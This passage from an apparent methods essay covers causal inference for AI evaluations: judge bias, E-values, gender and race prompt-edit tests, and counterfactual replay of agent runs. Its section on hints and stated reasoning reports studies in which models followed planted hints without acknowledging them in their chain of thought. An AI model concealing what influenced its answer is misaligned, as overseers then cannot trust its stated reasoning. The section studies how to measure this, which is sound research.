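The worst-case error derived for poor overlap between the old data and the new can be too large to be useful. When the earlier tests were used for calibration and the later ones for prediction, only about 18% of the two distributions overlapped, and the worst-case error was 3.3. An effect on a click rate can't exceed 1, so this bound rules out nothing. The actual error was at most 0.00013, about a ninth of the real effect.

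A company deciding whether to release a change needs a different kind of surrogate, one where the change's effect on the score predicts its effect on users. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves that surrogacy can hold exactly within every experiment even when the effect on the score does not help predict the effect on users. This could happen if the relation between score and outcome differed from one product change to the next. To learn how well one effect predicts the other, the company needs past changes for which it has both a score and an A/B test.

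A weak relationship in such records may be due to noise. In Schultzberg's example, the effect on the score explains 60% of the variation in the effect on users, but measurement error in both lowers the apparent figure to 24%. Across 183 headline changes from the Upworthy archive, the relationship was weak even though both measurements were precise, so noise was not the explanation. Under his decision rule, all 183 went to an A/B test. The archive was therefore poor for predicting the effects of individual changes, although it gave fairly good results for the average effect of question headlines.

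Schultzberg also shows that a judge model can reverse the sign of an effect if its accuracy differs between the two versions. Suppose a customer support agent answers 70% of questions correctly, and a new prompt lowers this to 65% but makes the wrong answers sound more confident. The judge accepts every correct answer, plus 10% of the old version's wrong answers and 40% of the new version's. The judged success rate rises from 73% to 79% while the true rate falls by five points. Adding test questions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. To detect it, the evaluator has to check the judge against human labels separately for each version.

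Even a perfectly measured score can mislead. Longer replies may score higher for completeness and still resolve fewer problems because customers stop reading. Similarly, doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The first results of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1989, showed that two of the drugs raised the death rate.

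Once a company releases changes based on scores alone, it also stops collecting the data that would reveal such a failure. Schultzberg proposes still sending a random fraction of the approved changes to an A/B test.

### Comparisons with a known answer

The easiest check on a matched comparison is to apply the same analysis where the true effect is zero. For example, a search tool can't help an agent add up numbers that are already in the prompt. If the agents with the tool still do better on such tasks after matching, the two groups differ in something that the evaluator didn't match on. She could also compare the two groups' success rates from the month before the company introduced the tool. Statisticians call these comparisons negative controls. A failed check is strong evidence of a problem, but a passed one is weaker evidence that the matching worked, because a hidden confounder might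 matter only for tasks that need a search.

Splitting identical runs at random into two groups tests the analysis. Any difference between the groups beyond chance points to a fault, such as a standard error that treats linked runs as independent. The test can't reveal confounding, because a random split introduces none.

Testing a method by adding artificial effects to real data requires a case where the true effect is zero. Persson and colleagues added effects of known size to the Upworthy click rates to see whether their method recovered them. When they added an effect of zero, all the estimates were within 0.0006 of zero. But the click rates still contained the real effect of question headlines, about −0.0012 across all the tests, so zero wasn't the right answer. Randomly swapping the labels within each test would have made the true effect zero. The larger artificial effects were more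 informative. The method recovered them well when the simulated outcomes were reliable, about half of them when the outcomes were noisier, and almost nothing when they were mostly noise.

A stricter check compares the matched estimate with a randomized experiment on the same question. The economist Robert LaLonde introduced it in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). He used a job-training program that had assigned applicants at random. The experiment showed that the program raised men's yearly earnings by almost $900. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have had to do. In one of these comparisons, the trainees earned over $15,000 less than the survey group. The usual statistical adjustments gave widely varying estimates, many far from the experimental result.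 In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba got much closer by matching on propensity scores, but later work found that their success depended heavily on which participants they included.

An evaluator of AI systems can copy LaLonde's design with only a few thousand runs. She assigns the search tool at random and records its effect. She then discards runs by a biased rule, for example keeping most of the easy tasks done with the tool and most of the hard ones done without it, and checks whether matching recovers the effect from the remaining runs. This tests whether her method can handle that particular bias, but not whether her real logs contain a different one.

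A randomized experiment gives a known average effect but not the effect for each case. Bynum and Cho built their sequence-driven SCMs to supply both. The researcher draws a causal graph in which each variable is a sentence with a few possible endings. The language model picks an ending for each variable, given only the sentences for that variable's direct causes. In a toy example, the variables are the weather, whether someone goes to the gym or for a run outside, and whether their marathon time will improve. Adjusting for the weather brought the estimated effect of the gym closer to the truth when the graph made the weather a confounder, but didn't help when the graph made it a collider.

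For their breast cancer benchmark, Bynum and Cho generated 1,000 datasets with each of two language models, GPT-2 and Llama-3-8b. They applied standard statistical methods to only the data a real study would have and compared the estimates with the true effects. Methods that adjusted for confounders estimated average effects better than a regression on the treatment alone. When they hid four of the fourteen variables (age, medical conditions, medication and menopausal status), accuracy dropped significantly. With these variables hidden, no method did well at estimating how the effect differed between patients. Some methods also reported a margin of error for individual patients, but the margins were often too narrow or uselessly wide.

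These results are a reason to be wary of claims about single cases based on matched logs. The analysts in the benchmark knew the causal graph but still failed when some confounders were missing.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

When an evaluator can't rule out a hidden confounder, she can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain her result. Suppose that the unsafe rates of 30% with a cue and 10% without it had come from logs, where nobody assigned the cue. The ratio of the two rates is 3. Let a be how many times more common the confounder is in runs with the cue, and b how many times more likely it makes an unsafe action. On its own, such a confounder can produce a ratio of at most

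ab / (a + b − 1)

VanderWeele and Ding (2017) define the E-value as the strength at which a confounder with a = b could just account for the whole result. Here a² / (2a − 1) = 3, which gives a = 3 + √6, or about 5.4. For any ratio R above 1, the formula is

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

A confounder that was five times as common in runs with the cue, and that made unsafe actions five times as likely, would therefore not be enough. One of the two numbers can be smaller if the other is larger, so 3.9 and 10 would be enough.

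The evaluator should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. With 100 runs in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio starts at about 1.55, which has an E-value of only 2.5.

How reassuring an E-value of 5.4 is depends on which confounders are plausible, and task difficulty can be a very strong one. In the search-tool logs, the raw success rates of 80% and 50% have a ratio of 1.6 and an E-value of 2.6. Difficulty explained the whole difference, because easy tasks were four times as common among the runs with the tool and 2.25 times as likely to succeed. Difficulty could be an even stronger confounder for unsafe actions. If agents act unsafely only on tasks that have no permitted solution, b is infinite, and the confounder can explain a ratio of 3 if such tasks are just three times as common in runs with the cue. An evaluator who quotes an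 E-value should therefore compare it with the strength of the confounders she measured. The E-value covers only confounding and does not account for a biased judge or groups formed after the treatment.

### Whether evidence without randomization can support a causal claim

Researchers disagree about how much these conditions and checks can achieve without random assignment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes the strict position that decisions about deployment and safety thresholds need causal evidence rather than correlations. For example, employees who use AI may perform better because the more motivated ones adopted it first. A study that can't credibly attribute its result to the AI system "cannot support claims about what AI access caused".

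This still allows evidence from other designs. The same sentence applies to a randomized trial whose control group secretly used AI. The guidelines don't cover observational studies or natural experiments, though they note that natural experiments may be more practical for some organizations. Jin and Syrgkanis make a stricter claim about the case they study, which is that if something unrecorded about users affects both their choice of model and their ratings, no amount of log data can identify the model's effect on ratings without a randomized experiment.

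Cinelli and colleagues also regard randomization as the gold standard, but they accept causal conclusions from other evidence when the assumptions are explicit and knowledge of the subject supports them. Their best example is smoking. Nobody randomly assigned people to smoke, and skeptics, including the statistician Ronald Fisher, doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues answered in 1959 with an argument much like the one behind the E-value. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so a hidden trait that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody could name such a trait, and several other kinds of evidence also supported a causal link.

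Cinelli and colleagues have the better general position, since the strict rule would also have rejected the evidence on smoking. But few comparisons of AI logs are nearly as strong as that evidence. Their ratios are usually smaller, and a strong confounder such as task difficulty is easy to name. Evaluators also have less need to rely on logs, because they can often assign a cue at random to a thousand runs in an afternoon, whereas researchers could not make people smoke for thirty years. When such an experiment is possible, evaluators should treat a difference in the logs as a reason to run it. The case for relying on matched logs is strongest for systems that no longer exist and deployments that nobody can repeat.

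## Changing one detail of a prompt

Evaluators who can run a model themselves can write two prompts that differ in one detail, such as a patient's gender or a hint at the answer, and compare the responses instead of searching logs for a matched case. This is the most common matched comparison in AI evaluation. The evaluator decides which prompt contains the detail, so nothing confounds the comparison.

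Editing a prompt is a true intervention on its text. Suppose a model recommends an urgent scan for "a 54-year-old man" but a routine visit when the evaluator changes "man" to "woman". If the sampling noise was the same in both runs, the changed word caused the different recommendation. But the evaluator usually wants to claim that the model treats women differently from men, which requires a further inference from the word to the attribute it expresses.

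### An edit changes more than its meaning

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit of this kind is a compound treatment, meaning that it changes other things along with the factor of interest. Replacing "man" with "woman" changes the patient's gender, but also which tokens the model reads and how well they fit the rest of the text. The evaluator could also have expressed the same gender with a pronoun, a title or a first name. If these versions have different effects, "the effect of the patient's gender" is not a single quantity, and the treatment is not well defined.

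Epidemiologists know this problem from treatments such as "exercise", which come in many forms. One remedy is to narrow the treatment until only one version is left. Another is to try many versions and show that they all have the same effect. Yang and colleagues choose a third, which is to accept an average over versions and ask whether it exceeds what a harmless change of wording would do. For each prompt, they

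1. make the targeted edit and measure the share of tokens it changes,
2. have GPT-5.2 reword the original prompt without changing its meaning, aiming for the same share of changed tokens to within half a percentage point, and
3. compare how far each of the two edits moves the model's output from its output on the original prompt.

In one example, a 28-year-old woman asks why her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the prompt's 58 tokens. The matching paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of how intense the ache is.

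The edits have to match in size because models change their answers more often after larger ones. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens in a set of medical cases, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer to one question in 6% of the cases. When they reworded 60%, it changed its answer in 14%.

The main example uses 919 diagnosis questions for which the patient's gender should not matter, chosen from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A model with eight billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase. The difference is about seven questions, well within chance, so the 14.9% is not strong evidence of gender bias.

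A related model with 70 billion parameters gave a different result. It changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The larger model changed its answers less often after both kinds of edit, which makes a small additional effect of gender easier to detect.

### Size and direction

Each percentage above is a flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer differs between the two prompts. A flip rate misses any change that leaves the answer the same, such as a drop in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%.

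Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) does register such a change. It measures the distance between two probability distributions P and Q by comparing each with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ_k P(k) log₂(P(k) / M(k))

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no outcomes. It is about 0.02 for the fall from 95% to 85%.

Neither measure shows the direction of a change. Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether each of 100 male patients needs a clinic visit. She then paraphrases each case and, separately, changes each patient to a woman:

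| | After the paraphrase | After the change to a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that went from yes to no | 7 | 13 |
| Answers that went from no to yes | 7 | 1 |
| Flip rate | 14% | 14% |
| Net change in "yes" answers | none | −12 points |

The flip rates are equal, and the average JSD would be equal too if the probabilities moved equally far in both columns. But the paraphrase changed individual answers without changing the totals, while the gender edit resulted in 12 fewer visits for women.

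To measure direction, Yang and colleagues use a signed regression:

Δ_i = β d_i + ε_i

Here Δ_i is the log-odds of the answer after the targeted edit minus the log-odds after the paraphrase, d_i is +1 if the edit changed a man to a woman and −1 if it changed a woman to a man, and ε_i is everything else. We estimate β by averaging d_i Δ_i over the cases. Random shifts cancel out in this average, leaving the shifts that follow the direction of the edit. If the data contain as many men as women, any shift that the paraphrase causes equally in every case also cancels.

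They tried this on 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The model had to say which of the two jobs each person had. For Qwen3-32B, the gender swap raised the flip rate by only 0.7 percentage points more than the paraphrase did. But β was about −0.5, so making the person a woman multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. That would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38% for a biography the model found evenly balanced. Few biographies were close to balanced, so few answers changed, and the flip rate alone would have made the model look practically unbiased.

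### Earlier findings against the new baseline

Yang and colleagues also repeated three published tests with paraphrases added. The first was MedPerturb, in which Gourabathina and colleagues had found that changes to gender and style influenced language models more than human experts. It has 100 patient cases and asks three yes-or-no questions about each, namely whether the patient can manage at home, whether they need a visit, and whether they need resources such as lab tests. Its four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hesitant words such as "maybe", or added colorful language with exclamations.

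The comparison covered two Llama models and five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, only five showed a larger effect from an edit than from a paraphrase. All five were for colorful language on the smaller model, and none were for either gender edit. After the colorful edit, the smaller model changed its answer about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase.

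The second was Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases in which a doctor decides whether to give a patient pain medication. In the original 2021 study, GPT-2 Large refused treatment to some groups, particularly Asian men, more often than to others. Yang and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of groups and found five significant differences, three of which put Asian men at a disadvantage. In four of those five comparisons, merely paraphrasing one group's text also significantly changed the probability of refusal. They think this casts doubt on whether race caused the differences.

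The doubt is reasonable, but two significant effects don't cancel each other out, and their sizes need to be compared. Their regression for GPT-2 allows this. It put the log-odds of treatment for Asian men 0.087 below the baseline when the baseline was the white patient's text with an irrelevant sentence in front, but only 0.004 below when it was a paraphrase of that text. For Black men, the estimates were 0.034 and 0.117 above the baseline. Because the race edit only went from white to another group, any average shift caused by the baseline edit became part of the estimate. Switching to the paraphrase raised both estimates by 0.083, which nearly eliminated the difference between Asian men and white patients but left the gap between Black and Asian men at 0.121. The two newer models they tested, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, showed no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian men against either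 baseline.

The third was DiscrimEval, in which a model makes 70 yes-or-no decisions about people whose age, race and gender are given in the prompt. Changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average for Llama-3.1-70B, a large effect. But none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of change have indistinguishable effects on the model.

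That conclusion is too strong, because none of the five measures they used on DiscrimEval takes the direction of a shift into account. Paraphrases could move the answers just as far, but if they moved some up and others down, the average shift would be close to zero rather than 1.00. The right test would compare the average shifts, as the regression did for the biographies. They considered the regression less suitable here because each contrast compares a group with a single reference person, but comparing averages doesn't require edits in the opposite direction.

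### When an edit does no more than a paraphrase

A gender edit that changes as many answers as a paraphrase may still have an effect. The comparison can hide a consistent direction in the changes, and it can miss an effect when there is too little data. In MedPerturb, the smaller model answered "yes" to the question about resources in 99 of the 100 cases, so there was very little to learn about flips from that question. Yang and colleagues add that some paraphrases may change the meaning. In a medical text, a small change of wording can make a symptom seem more serious. The baseline is then too high, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

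They also ran a second, weaker comparison that shows what a failure to beat the paraphrase leaves open. They sampled ten answers to each unchanged prompt and ten to each edited one, and tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance. The larger Llama model's answers did differ after a gender swap on two of the three questions. So the swap had an effect on this model, but not one that they could distinguish from the effect of rewording. Across all the edits, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded the sampling noise, and 12 of those 14 failed to exceed the paraphrase baseline. (The two comparisons use different statistics, which may account for some of the gap.)

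An evaluator who wants to claim that an edit has no important effect needs a different kind of test. She chooses the largest difference she would consider negligible and checks whether her confidence interval lies entirely within that margin. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, did this for 17 models, running some in several configurations. They gave the models the Q-Pain cases and six cases of their own, with patients of four races and two sexes. None of 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient showed a significant difference after correction. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a scale from 0 to 10, but they could not show equivalence for opioid prescriptions. In their first study, which used four models and only their own six cases, they could not exclude differences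 of about 20 percentage points, so they call the result "no detected difference, not proof of none".

Using only six cases, as they did, can also guarantee a null result. A two-sided test that treats each case as one observation gives its smallest possible p-value, 2/64 or 0.031, when all six cases shift in the same direction. That is too large to remain significant after correction for seven comparisons. The 50 Q-Pain cases don't have this problem.

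An edit may also beat the paraphrase baseline because the paraphrase changed less of the text. The colorful edits often rewrote so much that GPT-5.2 could not change as much without altering the meaning, so its paraphrases fell short of the target. Yang and colleagues think this mismatch is too small in most cases to explain the effect of colorful language. Even if the amount of change matched exactly, beating the baseline would show only that the targeted edit has more effect than ordinary rewording, not which part of the edit is responsible.

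### Running the same prompt twice

A paraphrase baseline measures how sensitive a model is to wording, while repeated runs of the same prompt measure only chance variation. Evaluators sometimes skip the repeated runs when they set the temperature to zero, but hosted models can still give different answers to the same prompt.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether a patient's gender affects the urgency level a model assigns. Young and Matthews took 9,346 records from a hospital emergency department in Boston, gave each patient an invented first name, and made a second version of each record with the opposite gender and a new name to match. Five models assigned each version a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The F/M ratio in the table is the number of pairs in which the female version got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the male version did.

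| Model | Flip rate, gender and name changed | F/M ratio | Flip rate, blinded pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

To measure chance variation, they ran 500 of the cases through Gemini twice with identical prompts. The answer changed in 2 of 499 usable pairs, or 0.4%. They conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender beyond chance.

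But this control covered only one model, and the last column suggests that the others behave differently. In the blinded condition, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both versions. The clinical details were already the same, so the blinded prompts should have been identical. Any flips between them would then be chance variation, which makes the blinded flip rate a repeated-run control for each model. None of the F/M ratios in this condition differs significantly from 1, which fits that reading.

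For Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano, changing the gender and name clearly produced more flips than repeating a prompt. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, it did not. The 43.8% for Nemotron is therefore no evidence that the model reacts to gender. (The chance variation may differ somewhat between blinded and full prompts, so the comparison is approximate.)

DeepSeek's flip rate is no higher than its noise, but it has the clearest gender bias of the five models. About 68% of its flips gave the woman the less urgent level, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Among patients with chest pain, 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man. Mistral changed about as many answers as DeepSeek but leaned slightly against the man, so the pattern in the made-up table of clinic visits also occurs in real models.

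Young and Matthews then separated the two parts of the edit for Gemini and DeepSeek:

| What changed | Gemini: flip rate | Gemini: F/M | DeepSeek: flip rate | DeepSeek: F/M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and name | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only, same gender and race | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |

With DeepSeek, changing only the word for the patient's gender puts women at a disadvantage, and changing the name to match makes the disadvantage larger. The gender-only edit also produces mismatched patients such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male".

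The figures for Gemini are harder to believe, because changing one detail produced more flips than changing two. Young and Matthews suggest that a name that fits the gender makes the model's answers more stable. A simpler explanation may be that they ran the separate edits through a different hosting service from the one that produced the original answers. If the two services often answer the same prompt differently, all the separate edits would show a similar excess of flips. They do, including a third edit that only removed the name and gender (18.0%). Sending the original prompts through the second service would have shown whether the change of service caused the excess. DeepSeek's runs all used one service, so they don't have this problem.

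Young and Matthews also conclude from the third edit that age accounts for part of DeepSeek's bias, but the two ratios they compare can't show this. The F/M ratio was 1.25 with the name and gender removed, and 1.00 with age removed as well. The first ratio compares an original prompt with a blinded one, while the second compares two blinded prompts that should be identical, so the second would be about 1 regardless of how age affects the model's output.

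Scores from different versions of a prompt should also be compared with scores from the same number of repeated runs. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same job application, loan application or medical case under names that suggest six combinations of race and gender. In an earlier draft, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the gap between two repeated runs, got about 2.4, and interpreted it as substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the gap between two, so a ratio near 2.4 is expected even if the names have no effect.

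### What a changed name changes

Name swaps come from field experiments on hiring. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than applicants with Black-sounding names when the résumés were otherwise identical. Researchers disagree about whether such a swap changes the applicant's race, the race the reader infers, the applicant's apparent social class, or just the name.

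Morla and colleagues say that a difference in outcomes between names in their benchmark can't simply be read as racial discrimination, because names that suggest race also suggest social class and can be more or less familiar. They argue that no name-based test can fully separate the three. When they asked models what the names suggested, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but the social class they inferred varied with race. A lower score for one group of names could therefore reflect either race or class. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes the related point that when a model links a surname with an elite university, this doesn't by itself show that the model will favor people with that surname.

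Morla and colleagues also distinguish a name swap from an SCM counterfactual about race. Changing the applicant's race in an SCM could also change their career, as changing gender could in the LIBERTy benchmark. A name swap leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged, so it measures at most the model's direct reaction to the race it infers from the name.

The effect may even come from one particular name. A test that compares only Greg with Jamal can't distinguish a reaction to Black-sounding names from a reaction to "Jamal". Young and Matthews therefore used two names for each group in their own pain cases and ten in the Q-Pain cases. They also ran versions that state the patient's race outright, because a label could trigger caution that models learned in training, while a name might not. They cite a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, which found that different cues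 for the same group changed the responses in only partly overlapping ways. The cue changed conclusions about the size and even the direction of bias, which is direct evidence that race does not have a single effect in a prompt.

How much the dispute matters depends on the claim. An evaluator can say that a hiring model scores the same résumé lower under the name Lakisha than under the name Emily without knowing why, and applicants named Lakisha are worse off whatever the reason. If she wants to say that the model discriminates by race, she should use many names for each group, choose names that suggest different social classes within each race, and add versions that state the applicant's race explicitly. If the effects agree, race is the most likely common cause. Otherwise, she should report the effect of each cue separately.

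### Hints and stated reasoning

Researchers also edit one detail of a prompt to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The evaluator asks a multiple-choice question and then asks it again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, its reasoning counts as faithful if it mentions the hint and unfaithful if it doesn't.

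The results vary widely. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study of models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 found rates of faithful reasoning as low as 25% for some hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that open-weight reasoning models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning 69.7% of the time when judged by a Claude Sonnet model, and 82.6% when judged by a combination of keyword search and another language model. For hints that encourage a model to agree with someone, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. A reported rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers identified acknowledgments and where they looked for them, since the models often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but not in the answer that users see.

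The paraphrase baseline matters here too, because a model may switch to the hinted answer for a reason other than the hint. The smaller DeepSeek-based model changed 14.1% of its MedQA answers after a paraphrase alone. If those changes were spread evenly over the other three options, the model would have switched to any given one of them on about 4.7% of questions without a hint. An explanation of such a switch needn't mention the hint, because the hint didn't cause it.

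Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 120 questions and mentions the hint on 60 of them. The mention rate, as usually calculated, is 50%. If 30 of the 120 would have switched anyway, the hint caused only 90 switches. The mention rate among those 90 could be as high as 67%, if the model mentioned the hint in none of the other 30, or as low as 33%, if it mentioned the hint in all of them. To estimate how many switches would have happened anyway, the evaluator can replace the hint with an irrelevant sentence of the same length and count how often the model switches to the same option. Rerunning the question without the hint would show only how many switches happen by chance.

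A hint is also a compound treatment. The sentence about the professor names an answer, appeals to authority and puts an unusual remark into an exam question. *Lie to Me* found that models of every family acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved rule-breaking. Models may be more reluctant to admit social influence, but a leaked answer is also stranger to find in a prompt and so more likely to draw a comment. An evaluator could test the second explanation with a sentence that mentions the professor or the leak but names no answer. If the model comments on the leak just as often, its remarks are weak evidence of what influenced its choice.

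*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The hint might draw the model's attention to option A, and the model might then work through A and produce an argument that leads it to choose A. Both the hint and the argument would be causes of the answer, and the reasoning would be accurate about the argument but omit the hint. The hint test shows that the reasoning is incomplete, which matters to anyone who relies on it to detect outside influence, but it doesn't show that the stated argument had no effect on the answer. To test that, an evaluator has to change the argument instead of the prompt. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changed.

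## Replaying an agent's run with one change

When a model answers a single question, an evaluator who changes the prompt only has to recompute the answer. An agent's run also contains its tools' replies. If the Tokyo travel agent had received a calmer prompt, it might have searched for trains on the previous evening. The agent never ran that search, so the log has no reply to it and the evaluator has to get one from another source.

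An evaluator could send the new search to the live booking site, but its seats and prices have changed since the original run. The new reply affects the agent's next action, which affects the next reply, so one changed action can alter everything after it. Recording the language model's random numbers doesn't solve this, because the site's replies also vary independently of the model.

### Equations for an agent and its environment

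*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* describes a run with four variables: the user's prompt X, the agent's action A, the environment's response Z and the agent's final report Y. The main path is X → A → Z → Y. X and A also have direct arrows to Y, because the agent sees the prompt and its own action when it writes the report.

| Equation | What happens | Does the evaluator know the equation? | Does she know the noise? |
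|---|---|---|---|
| A = f_A(X, U_A) | The model chooses an action | Yes, with the weights and the sampler | Yes, if she recorded it |
| Z = f_Z(A, U_Z) | The environment responds | No, she needs a simulator | No, she has to infer it |
| Y = f_Y(X, A, Z, U_Y) | The model writes the report | Yes, with the weights and the sampler | Yes, if she recorded it |

In a longer run, the first two rows repeat at every step with new noise, as in Pona and colleagues' two-equation model. The second row causes most of the difficulty. For the Tokyo agent, U_Z would include every other customer's bookings.

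### A test on a simulated mobile network

The study tests these equations on an agent that configures a 5G base station. An operator types a request, such as 5 Mbps each for eight users for ten seconds, and Llama 3 8B-Instruct turns it into settings. The network returns each user's data rate and delay over time, and Llama summarizes them in a report. The operator can then ask what report Llama would have written if the request had specified a different scheduler (the rule for sharing capacity), number of users, amount of traffic or duration.

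The "real" network was an emulator built with the simulation software ns-3. For f_Z, the researchers used a simpler ns-3 program that left out rapid changes in signal strength and small queueing delays. They built this simulator by hand, although they call it learned. The learned part is a small neural network that infers the noise from the settings and the response. They trained it on simulator runs with random settings and known noise.

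To answer a question about a different request, their method

1. uses this network to draw a noise value that could explain the original response,
2. gives the model the new prompt with its recorded noise U_A, which yields new settings,
3. runs the simulator with the new settings and the inferred noise, and
4. has the model write a report on the result with its recorded noise U_Y.

The researchers could check the answers because they could rerun the emulator on the new prompt with the original random seed. They compared their method with two ordinary reruns of the new prompt, one on the emulator and one on the simulator, both with fresh noise. These are the results for 100 test cases:

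| Measure | Replay with inferred noise | Fresh run on the emulator | Fresh run on the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, data rate | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Mean absolute error, delay | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Peak correlation with the true series, data rate | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Peak correlation with the true series, delay | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Error in the share of time above 5 Mbps | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
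| Error in the share of time above 15 ms | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The replay came closest on every measure, even though one of its competitors used the emulator itself. GPT-4 compared the written reports with the correct one and preferred the replay's report in 92 cases and the emulator rerun's in the other 8. (The judge's prompt, as printed in the paper, lists the replay's report first, which may have helped it.)

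A single rerun is a weak baseline, though, because its own chance variation adds to its error. If the variation between runs is roughly normal, averaging many reruns would cut the mean absolute error by about 30%, to around 0.20 for the data rate and 0.37 for the delay. The replay would still be clearly more accurate for the data rate, but hardly more accurate for the delay.

### A guarantee for a set of answers

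Several noise values may explain the same response, so the method can produce different reports. The researchers therefore also generate a set of reports and guarantee how often the set will contain a good one. Three thresholds control the set: how good a report must be to enter it, how similar it may be to the reports already there, and how good the best one must be before the program stops.

They choose the thresholds with conformal calibration, which uses cases with known answers to limit the error rate on new ones. For each choice of thresholds, they count the calibration cases in which no report in the set matches the correct one. If there are N such failures in n cases, and the researchers will tolerate a failure rate of ε, they compute

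p = Σ_{k=0}^{N} C(n, k) ε^k (1 − ε)^{n−k}

The p-value p is the probability of N or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε, and the thresholds pass if p is small enough. With 150 calibration cases, a tolerance ε of 10% and a single choice of thresholds to test at the 5% level, they pass with at most 8 failures. The test guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration cases, the failure rate on new cases is at most ε. The researchers choose δ, here 5%.

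The guarantee holds on average over cases like the calibration cases, not for each answer, and a language model decides what counts as a match. It also requires calibration cases with known counterfactuals, which the researchers got by rerunning the emulator with the same seed. Nobody can do that with a live network or booking site. An evaluator who can rerun the environment this way doesn't need to infer its noise.

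The study is good evidence that recovering the environment's noise works better than a single fresh run when a good simulator exists. But it covers only one base station, four adjustable settings and one round of action. The researchers tested four levels of realism in the simulator, and the errors grew as realism fell. Even the least realistic level used the same software and single-cell layout as the emulator. We can therefore infer little from these results about agents on the open web, where the environment includes people and websites that nobody can simulate this closely.

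### When the same token means a different action

The network agent writes out its settings, so a token keeps its meaning when the prompt changes, but in other tasks the meaning may change too. Pona and colleagues give the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear in the woods. It can face the bear (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3), and it answers "2". An evaluator asks what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle instead. In the lion scenario, option 2 is to face the lion, and options 1 and 3 are cautious.

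Inferring the token noise favors the observed token, here "2", so the token-level method would predict that an agent that hid from a bear is more likely to face a lion.

Their alternative, called Abstract Counterfactuals, adds a variable for the meaning of the action, in this case cautious or courageous. It has three steps:

1. From the observed category (cautious), infer the noise behind the category and ignore the token.
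2. Use that noise to compute the probability of each category in the new scene.
3. Divide each category's probability among its actions, in proportion to how likely the model is to choose them in the new scene.

Suppose the model normally picks options 1, 2 and 3 in the lion scene with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. Options 1 and 3 are the cautious ones, so it is cautious half the time. If step 2 raises the probability of caution to 80%, option 1 rises to 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 32%, option 3 rises to 48%, and option 2, facing the lion, drops to 20%. The evaluator can estimate these probabilities from samples, without access to the model's weights.

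One test of Abstract Counterfactuals had GPT-2 XL continue 250 biographies, then steered the model from writing about men towards writing about women. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with Abstract Counterfactuals and 40% with token-level counterfactuals. Another test changed the last token of prompts taken from Reddit comments and classified the emotion of the continuation. For GPT-2 XL, the most likely emotion changed in 2% of cases with Abstract Counterfactuals and 32% with token-level counterfactuals. For a small Llama model, the figures were 5% and 37%.

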